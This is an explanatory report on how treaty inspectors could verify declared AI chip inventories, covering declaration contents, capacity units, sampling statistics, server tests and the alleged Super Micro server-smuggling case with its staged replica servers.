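# Verifying declared AI compute under a treaty: what on-site inspectors can and cannot establish

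## What a compute declaration says and what a treaty asks of inspectors

A compute declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of how many AI chips it holds, which models they are, and where they are located. Several research groups have drafted international agreements to limit or monitor the development of advanced AI, and most of these drafts depend on knowing where the chips are. The operator would declare its chips, and an inspectorate (another state or an international body that sends inspectors) would check the declaration against what its inspectors found on site. The inspected state or operator is called the host. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on how inspections would go comes from the proposals, arms control and the policing of chip exports.

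### The hardware, and why proposals single it out

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Because chip generations differ so much in speed, people who write about AI policy often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one H100. Operators usually install several accelerators (eight is common for the H100) in a server, a machine that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is the cabinet that holds servers.

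The most restrictive of the detailed proposals comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They accept that better algorithms also advance AI, and they would restrict some research too. They claim that verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that have few other uses. An algorithm, by contrast, can be carried on a memory stick.

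Chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and one firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines the factories need. A treaty body could monitor so few suppliers, but it could not monitor software in the same way.

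Hardware is still a proxy for the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent. Algorithms improve, so a given amount of computing yields a more capable model each year, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any limit would have to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. Inspectors can find out whether the host keeps to the limit, but not whether it is set at the right level.

### Where diplomacy stands

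No treaty in force obliges a state to declare its AI chips, and the United States and China have so far agreed to far less than that. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their nearly identical statements side by side. By mid-November the channel was still not operational, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

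Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had reached an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements that followed the talks mentions this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Hours before the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

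Unofficial talks have also focused on military use. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue since 2019, and in September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, published recommendations for both governments. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* lists red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the subject as acceptable uses of AI in national security. These are rules of conduct, and a measure such as the hotline can work without anyone counting chips.

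When governments act on hardware, they do so to restrict each other's access to it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the same week the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, whose promises include joint action against smuggling. Export controls produce records that a treaty inspectorate would want, such as licences and shipping documents, but they don't give anyone the right to enter a foreign data centre and count the chips.

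### What a usable declaration contains

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing hardware to come under a treaty through declarations that each party makes on joining. By their count, seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Arms control suggests the level of detail such a registry needs. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, every missile and heavy bomber carried its own identifying number, and the parties exchanged databases twice a year. For AI hardware, inspectors would need at least the following:

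- every site and building that holds accelerators, with the operator and, where someone else owns the hardware, the owner;
- the exact chip model, including the variant, because the H100 that plugs into a standard expansion slot has only about three-quarters of the peak speed of the H100 in an eight-chip server;
- the serial number of each accelerator and of the server around it;
- a rack map, which gives the position of each server in each hall;
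- spares, failed units awaiting repair and stock still in its boxes;
- transfers in and out since the previous declaration, with dates and the other party's name;
- a cut-off date and hour at which all of this was true.

Inspectors can test a compute declaration mainly because it lists serial numbers. If it gave only a total, a host could support that figure by moving the same servers from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors. A list of serial numbers gives inspectors thousands of separate claims that could prove false, and the rack map shows where to check each one.

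The cut-off date matters because the hardware at a large site keeps changing. Accelerators fail, technicians swap them, and new deliveries arrive every week. Without a fixed date, the host can attribute any discrepancy to a later change, and the inspectors cannot show otherwise. Undeclared spares create a similar problem, because the operator can use them to explain a surplus innocently or to fill a gap quickly.

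### A running example, and how its capacity depends on the unit

Suppose that a fictitious operator declares one site with 2,560 servers, each holding eight H100s, for a total of 20,480 accelerators. With four servers to a rack, the site has 640 racks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so the site would draw roughly 20 megawatts. The example uses the H100's real specifications.

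Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. The capacity of the site is then

20,480 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The capacity figure in that line depends heavily on "16-bit", which is the precision, or the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but the numbers coarser, so developers choose a precision that their task can tolerate. Much scientific simulation uses 64 bits, while AI training uses 16 and increasingly 8. Nvidia also advertises speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half of the numbers in one of the tables are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. A declaration could therefore truthfully give any of several capacities for the same 20,480 chips.

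| Basis of the figure | One H100, trillion operations per second | The site, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| TF32, Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format | 495 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The declared capacity grows almost sixtyfold from the top row to the bottom, even though the hardware is unchanged. An operator could pick a row near the top to look small, or one near the bottom to get more credit for dismantling capacity.

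US export rules avoid part of this problem with a measure called total processing performance, which Koopmanschap and Barten mention as an alternative unit. It multiplies speed by the number of bits and ignores sparsity. For the H100, the result is about 15,800 at either 16 bits (989 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8), with a difference of less than a tenth of a percent.

Converting between chips is harder, because chips differ in more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under export limits. It has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but faster memory (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 does that work well. A hall with 1,000 H20s can correctly be counted as about 150 H100-equivalents if the treaty converts by arithmetic speed, or nearly 1,200 if it converts by memory speed.

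Operators should declare chip models and serial numbers, and the treaty should set a single table that everyone then uses to convert the declared chips to H100-equivalents. Inspectors can verify that a chip is an H20, but negotiators should decide what an H20 counts for in H100-equivalents, and inspection reports should not record a dispute over that figure as a discrepancy.

### Correctness, completeness and use

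Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The same distinction applies to compute declarations. If the operator lists 2,560 servers and all of them are in their racks as described, the declaration is correct. If another 300 are in a building across the road that the treaty also covers, the declaration is still correct but incomplete.

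A host can understate its hardware to hide machines that are still at the declared site, or overstate it to hide machines that have been moved elsewhere. Overstating can be the more serious. An operator who has secretly moved 300 of a site's 2,560 servers to a secret site will want to keep declaring all 2,560, since a sudden fall to 2,260 would prompt questions. Inspectors who find fewer chips than the host declared should worry about where the rest have gone.

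Inspectors face five separate questions, and a method that answers one may be useless for the others. The first is whether a declared item exists, which an inspector can settle for a single server by walking to the stated rack and finding a server in the stated slot. The second is whether the item is what its label claims. A casing marked as an eight-chip H100 server might contain older accelerators, dead ones, or none, and looking at the front panel will not reveal this. The third is whether the count is right. If an inspector examines only some of the servers, every one she examines can be genuine while the total is off by hundreds. The fourth is whether the declaration leaves anything out, such as hardware in a locked storeroom, a second building or a site in another province. The fifth is what the hardware is used for. Even a perfect inventory cannot establish this, because an H100 that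 is training a forbidden model looks just like one that is answering customers' questions.

A declaration is correct if the hardware it lists exists and matches its description, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Counting the hardware tests both, since the declaration is incorrect if inspectors find fewer items than declared and incomplete if they find more. The inventory does not cover how the hardware is used. Correctness is much easier to test because inspectors can work through the list. To test completeness, they have to look for hardware that isn't on any list, with no natural point at which to stop.

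*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known framework for the wider problem. It divides verification slightly differently, into declared and undeclared *uses* of computing. For declared uses, the verifier must establish that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier must account for everything that known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

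Inspectors cannot answer any of these four directly from a hardware declaration, but they need it to account for known data centres. One method Baker and colleagues describe is to add up the computing that the declared workloads used and compare the total with what the site could have delivered. This comparison depends on an accurate figure for the site's capacity. Suppose the example operator has 22,528 accelerators but declares 20,480. Every declared workload can then be consistent with the declared capacity while 2,048 chips remain free for something else. At half their peak 16-bit speed, a fair assumption for a well-run training job, these chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in eleven or twelve days, enough to reach the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run outright.

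Baker and colleagues also point out that a host that breaks the rules may refuse to cooperate, so inspectors never see the violation. A treaty can address this by defining the refusal itself as a breach. Similarly, if the treaty requires hosts to declare the serial number of every accelerator, an unlisted H100 is a violation whatever it is computing, and inspectors don't need to prove anything more about it.

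### How the limit sets the size of the task

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical limits and four concentrate on verification methods, leaving the numbers open. Besides the proposal by Scher and colleagues, those with numerical limits are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Some of the limits apply to training runs and are measured in total operations, while others apply to hardware and are measured in operations per second. The H100 figures in brackets are converted at 16-bit precision.

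| Proposal | Training run: monitored or licensed above | Training run: banned above | Hardware: monitored or licensed above | Hardware: banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no limit | 10²⁵ | no limit | no limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ per second (about 10,000 H100s) |
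| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ per second (about 100,000 H100s) |

The proposed limits vary widely. The example site would be lawful under Scher and colleagues' rules if it were a monitored facility, would need a licence under Aguirre's, and would have about twice the compute that Miotti and colleagues' ceiling allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list the hardware limits without stating the numerical precision, which matters near a limit. A site with 6,000 H100s comes to 5.9 × 10¹⁸ at 16 bits, below the 10¹⁹ ceiling, but 1.2 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits, above it.

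The case for a very low hardware limit rests on how long a small cluster would take to complete a large training run. A thousand H100s at half of peak speed need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred need between seven and eight months. Sixteen need four years, so their owner would do better to wait for faster chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so their limit leaves universities and small firms some room. But the same sixteen chips could pass 10²² operations unmonitored in about two weeks, and their proposal requires approval and monitoring for training runs at that level.

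A low limit brings more sites into scope for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten quote estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100-equivalents). These counts include data centres of every kind. Most hold few accelerators or none, but someone has to confirm that. A facility with sixteen H100-equivalents would be well below even the 0.1-megawatt size and would have no outward feature that revealed it. Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites to visit by moving chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, which would mean less travel but require a permanent staff.

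A lower treaty limit also makes inspection harder within each site. An inspectorate has to set a significant quantity, the smallest amount of missing or hidden hardware that it must be able to detect, and a lower limit makes that quantity smaller. Scher and colleagues' rule allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Each server at the example site contains eight, so three stolen servers would break the rule, and inspectors must be able to notice three missing from 2,560. The corresponding number is about 13 servers under Miotti and colleagues' licensing limit and about 127 under Aguirre's. If a treaty had only the 10¹⁹ ceiling, an operator would have to remove around half the site before the missing chips alone could exceed it, and inspectors would probably notice that by walking through the halls.

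Even a detection target of three servers may be too lax for one site. An operator could take one server from each of three sites and assemble them elsewhere. Each site would then be short by one server in thousands, which would look just like a clerical error. The inspectorate must either add up small shortfalls across all of an operator's sites or set the significant quantity for each site below the treaty's limit.

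## Counting and sampling hardware in the data centre

Inspectors who must detect three missing servers among 2,560 can examine every server, or examine a random sample and calculate how likely it was to expose a fraud. Either way they need a procedure for the visit, and the most detailed one so far comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export rules, could confirm that exported chips are still at the authorised site. Private auditors accredited by the bureau could do the same work.

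Arms control inspectors have more experience with counting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has well-developed rules for sampling declared items. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, with tightly structured tasks such as counting the reentry vehicles on a missile. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats New START as a suggestive precedent for data centres.

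### The visit, step by step

The operator sends documents before the inspectors travel. Avellar and Grunewald ask for the inventory list with serial numbers, the rack map, shipping and receiving logs, the export licence and end-use statement, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Under a treaty, the declaration would cover most of this. Without the inventory list, inspectors can't do much, although they may still notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

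A request for documents also warns the host that a visit is coming. The IAEA avoids this at some nuclear fuel plants through "mailbox" declarations. The operator submits its data in near real time, whether or not a visit is due. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and check the plant against figures that the operator can no longer change. An AI inspectorate could use the same system for the inventory list and the repair log.

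When the inspectors arrive, the host stops all installations, removals and transfers at an agreed minute, and the count refers to that minute. Avellar and Grunewald's procedure has no such freeze. A treaty count needs one, so that staff cannot move servers ahead of the inspectors and have them counted twice. The servers can go on computing throughout. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests how to police the exits: inspectors watch the doors of rooms and of the building, and examine whatever leaves a room they have not yet inspected. (He is also the lead author of the RAND working paper on verification.)

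A freeze need not disrupt the operator much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate the example site, with 20,480 accelerators, would replace about 92 a year, so an eleven-day freeze would leave around three failed units waiting for replacement. A fleet that trains models day and night may well have more failures. At the same rate, about eight serial numbers will be out of date when a declaration is a month old, so the inspectors need a repair log that runs up to the start of the freeze.

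Next the inspectors walk through the building with the rack map. At the example site they should find 640 racks, each with four servers, in the positions that the operator declared. They also compare the walls with the plans, a check known in nuclear safeguards as "design information verification". Baker would use it to find secret rooms, and would also have inspectors look for chips in areas where the operator says there are none. The inspectors count the servers as they go, which checks the total but not the identity of any machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines unique identifiers, to show that the right chips are present, with a full count, to show that none is missing.

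The inspectors draw their sample only after this. They pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and have the host lead them to each server, which reveals any that are declared but missing. They also pick rack positions at random and check the serial number of each server they find there against the declaration, which reveals any that the operator left out. Baker treats these as separate inspections, one for diverted chips and one for undeclared ones.

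At each selected server, the inspectors compare the serial number with the list and the map, then carry out any further tests the treaty allows. If the host cannot produce a server because it is away for repair, they record it as unverified. They should not accept a substitute, since the host would offer one it expects to pass.

Avellar and Grunewald want timestamped and geotagged photographs of the equipment and screenshots of the matching inventory records. The final report lists the number and serial numbers of the chips inspectors verified, the discrepancies, any explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for follow-up.

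### How many servers to check

Call a server false if it is missing or is not what the declaration describes. Let N be the number of declared servers, D the number of false ones among them, and n the number that inspectors check. Assume for now that inspectors always recognise a false server when they check it. They then fail to find one only if all D false servers lie outside the sample.

The first false server escapes with probability (N − n)/N, because N − n of the N servers are outside the sample. If it escapes, the second has N − n − 1 safe places left out of N − 1, and so on for all D of them:

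chance of missing them all = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

The detection probability P is one minus this product. Statisticians know the underlying distribution as the hypergeometric, and a computer can find the smallest n that reaches a given P. There is also a good approximation for working by hand. The D factors differ only slightly from one another, so each can be replaced by the middle one, which equals 1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2). This gives

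1 − P ≈ (1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2))^D

and therefore

n ≈ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

Suppose that 128 of the example site's 2,560 servers are false and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 128th root of 0.05 is about 0.9769, so the first bracket is 0.0231. The second bracket is 2,496.5, and the product is 57.8, so they check 58 servers.

| False servers among 2,560 | H100s declared in them | Servers to check for 95% | Share of the site |
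|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 58 | 2% |
| 10 | 80 | 662 | 26% |
| 3 | 24 | 1,617 | 63% |
| 2 | 16 | 1,988 | 78% |
| 1 | 8 | 2,432 | 95% |

A target of 128 servers is close to what Aguirre's licensing limit would require, and inspectors can meet it with a small sample. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose is reached with only two stolen servers, and inspectors would have to check 1,988 servers to catch a thief at that point. If they wait until a third is stolen, they still have to check 1,617. With samples that large, they might as well count every server.

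The IAEA uses a slightly simpler formula, N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D)), which gives 60 in the first row, 663 in the second and matches the table in the other rows. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that the agency's formula overstates the required sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. Election auditors have a similar problem, and Aslam, Popa and Rivest developed an easily calculated upper bound for it in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) gives a rule of thumb for 95% confidence, N × (1 − e^(−3/D)), which also gives 60 in the first row. When many servers are false, this is roughly 3N/D, which an inspector can work out in her head.

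A larger site needs only a slightly larger sample if inspectors are looking for a fixed percentage of false servers, as in an opinion poll. At a site ten times the size, with 25,600 servers, they would need 59 checks to detect a false declaration if 5% of the servers were false. But a treaty that limits hardware sets a fixed quantity, and detecting two false servers among 25,600 would take 19,876 checks. When the number of false servers is fixed, the number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the site.

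If inspectors check 58 servers and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 128 are false. But the same 58 checks would have had only about a one in five chance of exposing ten false servers, and less than a one in twenty chance of exposing two. An inspection report should therefore state how large a fraud the sample was designed to find.

The inspectorate could also accept a lower detection probability. The IAEA's usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, so 95% is demanding by nuclear standards. With two false servers, reaching those levels would take 271, 750 and 1,751 checks. Four visits at 20%, each with a fresh sample, would raise the chance of detection to 59% if the servers stayed false throughout. That may be enough to deter a state with a lot to lose, although a thief could have used the hardware for months before the fourth visit.

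### Why the inspectors must choose

The formula works only if every server has the same chance of selection and the host can't predict which ones will be selected. If the host chose the sample and had 128 false servers on the floor, it could show inspectors all 2,432 genuine ones with no chance of detection. A fixed pattern is also vulnerable, because a host that knows inspectors will check every 44th server from the door can put the false ones in between.

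Inspectors should also draw the sample after the freeze and reveal the serial numbers a few at a time. A sample of 58 from a site with 128 false servers contains, on average, about three of them. If the host receives all 58 serial numbers the evening before, it can hide the fraud by filling only those three positions with relabelled genuine servers from elsewhere in the building.

The host may worry that inspectors will use a "random" draw as a pretext to look at its most sensitive machines. One solution is for each side to write down a number in secret, then for both to reveal their numbers at the same time and use the sum to seed the random selection, so neither side can steer it alone.

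The host can also exploit unequal checking. Suppose that inspectors check 78% of the servers in racks but only 10% of the boxed spares. A host that steals two servers faces a detection probability of about 19% if it takes both from the spares, compared with about 95% if it takes both from the racks. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) calculate which mix of thefts is least likely to be detected. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, which uses invented but realistic figures, the cheat takes about a fifth of the target quantity from one group of cylinders and the rest from another, and inspectors have an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft.

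Checking the same share of servers at every site removes this advantage, even if the host takes one server from each of three sites. If inspectors check 63% of the servers at each site, each stolen server has a 37% chance of escaping detection. The chance that all three escape is about 5%, the same as if all three had been taken from one site. However, the inspectorate has to visit all three sites and follow up even a single false server at any of them.

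### When a check can miss a false server

The discussion so far has assumed that inspectors recognise every false item they check. The IAEA distinguishes between the selection probability, the chance that a false item is in the sample, and the identification probability, the chance that the inspector then recognises it as false. A server check can fail because the inspector doesn't recognise a false item in the sample. US prosecutors alleged in a 2026 case that smugglers had staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. An inspector who read only the stickers might have passed every replica.

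If a check recognises a false server one time in five, the detection probability for the 58-server sample falls from 95% to about 44%. One server in twenty is false, so each check has about a 1% chance of exposing the fraud (0.05 × 0.2), and the chance that all 58 checks fail is about 0.99^58, or 56%. The inspectors would have to check just under 300 servers to get back to 95%.

When the fraud is small, inspectors cannot reach 95% detection with this check even by inspecting every server. If two of the 2,560 servers are false and the check misses each with probability 0.8, inspectors miss both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, which leaves a 36% chance of detecting the fraud. To reach 95% with a full count, they need a check that recognises a false server at least 78% of the time. If the check never recognises a false server, the detection probability is zero whether they apply it to 58 servers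 or to all of them.

These figures assume that each check succeeds or fails independently, and Bevill and colleagues similarly assume that error is purely random. Independence is doubtful for servers, because a host that builds 128 replicas will probably build them all the same way, so if one replica defeats a test, the others will too. If "one in five" means a 20% chance that the inspectors' test works against this kind of replica at all, then 58 checks give them a 19% chance of detection and a full count gives 20%. They would gain more from running a second, different test on a few servers than from repeating the first a thousand times.

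Nuclear inspectors combine cheap and expensive checks for a related reason. Nuclear Engineering International describes checks that range from looking for missing items, through weighing and radiation measurements accurate to between 1% and 10%, to laboratory analysis accurate to between 0.1% and 1%. The IAEA spreads its sample across these methods and takes as few of the most precise measurements as it can.

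A host could divert 16 H100s by taking two whole servers, or by taking one accelerator from each of 16 servers and leaving the casings in place. Inspectors who only look at front panels will never notice the second method. If they open servers and count the accelerators inside, they need to open 436 for a 95% chance of finding an incomplete one. If the host instead took two whole servers and replaced them with convincing shells, inspectors would need to open 1,988 for the same chance of finding a shell. Inspectors don't know which method the host has chosen, so they have to plan for the one their checks are least likely to catch.

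### Time and staff

IAEA inspections are a useful comparison for the labour involved. According to an IAEA publication quoted by Baker, the annual inventory check at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days.

Suppose ten inspectors work in pairs, eight hours a day, at the example site. We assume that a pair would need about ten minutes to find a server, read its serial number, photograph it and record the result, and about an hour if they also had to shut the server down, open it and test it.

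| Servers checked | Working days at ten minutes each | Working days at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | less than half a day | 1.5 |
| 662 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,988 | 8 | 50 |
| 2,560 | 11 | 64 |

A full count of serial numbers would take about as long as a large nuclear inventory. If inspectors also opened every server, the count would take ten of them about three months, and the operator would lose computing time on each machine.

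Baker is optimistic about the worldwide inspection workload, but his calculation assumes that a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips. He estimates that even if the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would have to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation. For a violation of 16 chips, the formula above gives about 335 million. The total inspection time depends far more on the size of the smallest violation inspectors must catch than on how fast each inspector can work.

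Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but would reserve it for high-risk exports because of the labour. One of their less labour-intensive options is a video walkthrough, in which staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs them. This saves travel, but a host can stage or fake the pictures more easily than a physical visit. Another option is to name random serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an embassy or similar office. Under the same sampling formula, inspectors would have to call in 59 chips to notice 1,024 missing from 20,480, which a courier could manage, but 3,496 chips to notice 16 missing.

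Scher and colleagues instead propose continuous verification at declared sites. They point out that American slaughterhouses already cannot legally operate without a federal inspector present. Two resident pairs of inspectors, opening ten servers a day between them, could check all 2,560 in about a year of working days. By then, the first servers would not have been opened for a year, so the inspectors would need seals or cameras to show that those machines had not changed.

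## Testing whether a server is genuine and working

Whether inspectors recognise a false server depends on which tests they use. These range from reading the server's label, which takes seconds, to sending one of its chips to a laboratory, which takes weeks and destroys the chip. No inspectorate has run such tests under a treaty, so the times below are rough estimates. They assume two inspectors and one of the operator's technicians, and exclude the time needed to find the server. Tests further down the table generally prove more.

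| Test | Time | Disruption to the operator | Deception it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | under a minute | none | a replica with the right sticker |
| Examine label and casing for tampering | 5 to 10 minutes | none | a carefully moved sticker, or a genuine casing without its chips |
| Open the case | 30 minutes | the server stops work | dead chips, or dummy parts that look right |
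| Identify the chips on the board | 2 to 4 hours | half a day offline, some risk of damage | forged markings, dead chips, lookalike models |
| Switch the server on | 15 minutes | the server does no useful work | software that reports chips which aren't there |
| Run a benchmark the inspectors choose | 15 minutes or more | the same | a faster chip running slowly, or chips in another building |
| Dismantle a chip in a laboratory | weeks | the operator loses the chip | false chips outside the sample |

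### Labels, casings and boards

A serial number on a sticker proves very little, because the host wrote the declaration and can print a sticker to match it. Inspectors who examine the sticker closely may find residue from an older one, a lifted edge, or a typeface that differs from the maker's, but they need genuine labels for comparison. Some security labels leave a pattern behind when peeled off, but heat softens many adhesives enough for a label to come off intact. An intact label also doesn't show that the accelerators are still inside, since a thief could remove them and leave the casing in the rack.

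Inspectors could detect a crude fake, such as an empty casing, by weighing it. Nvidia's own eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and an empty casing weighs far less unless the host adds ballast.

To open a server, a technician shuts it down, disconnects it and slides out the tray that holds the accelerators. The inspectors then see eight tall heat sinks, which cover the chips and the maker's markings on them. To expose the markings, the technician has to unscrew each heat sink and wipe off the thermal paste, and afterwards apply fresh paste and check that the chip still runs. Few operators would agree to this for more than a handful of servers.

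A chip's markings are weak evidence of what it is, because a forger can grind them off and etch new ones. Nvidia makes the H20 from the same basic design as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled, so the two are hard to tell apart by eye. A failed H100 also looks just like a working one. Any large operator has failed units, and a host that has moved working chips elsewhere could put failed ones in their place.

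### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that a group of smugglers staged an elaborate deception of this kind in 2025. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account consists of allegations from the indictment and the accompanying US Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

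Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, which need a licence for export to China. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 10,000 eight-chip servers, four times as many as the example site holds. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

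Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as the orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, the defendants Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

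To convince the auditors, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of these replicas for a US Commerce Department check that December. Before the December check, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes.

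Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, report that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether it worked.

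Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those counts, but no jury has yet considered the rest of the account.

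Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. An internal review in 2024 had examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone knew of diverted products. Gerut points out that the alleged smuggling was already going on at the time.

### What would have exposed the replicas

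Reading the stickers would not have exposed the replicas, because the group had prepared the stickers to pass that check. Inspecting them closely for tampering might have, although using a hair dryer is a good way to avoid leaving traces. Opening a box and then the casing inside would have exposed an empty casing immediately, but perhaps not one full of scrap circuit boards. Switching the machines on would have exposed every replica, because none of them worked.

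Checking one server would have been enough to expose the fakes if all the real ones were already in China, provided the inspector, not the host, chose which box to open. Finding two false servers among 2,560 is much harder. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors physically probe equipment to confirm that it works and examine labels for tampering. They also recommend checking everyone present against the staff list sent in advance, which might have caught the supposed law-firm assistant. The "friendly" auditor is harder to guard against with a test, so a treaty should not let the host, or anyone with a stake in the result, choose the inspectors.

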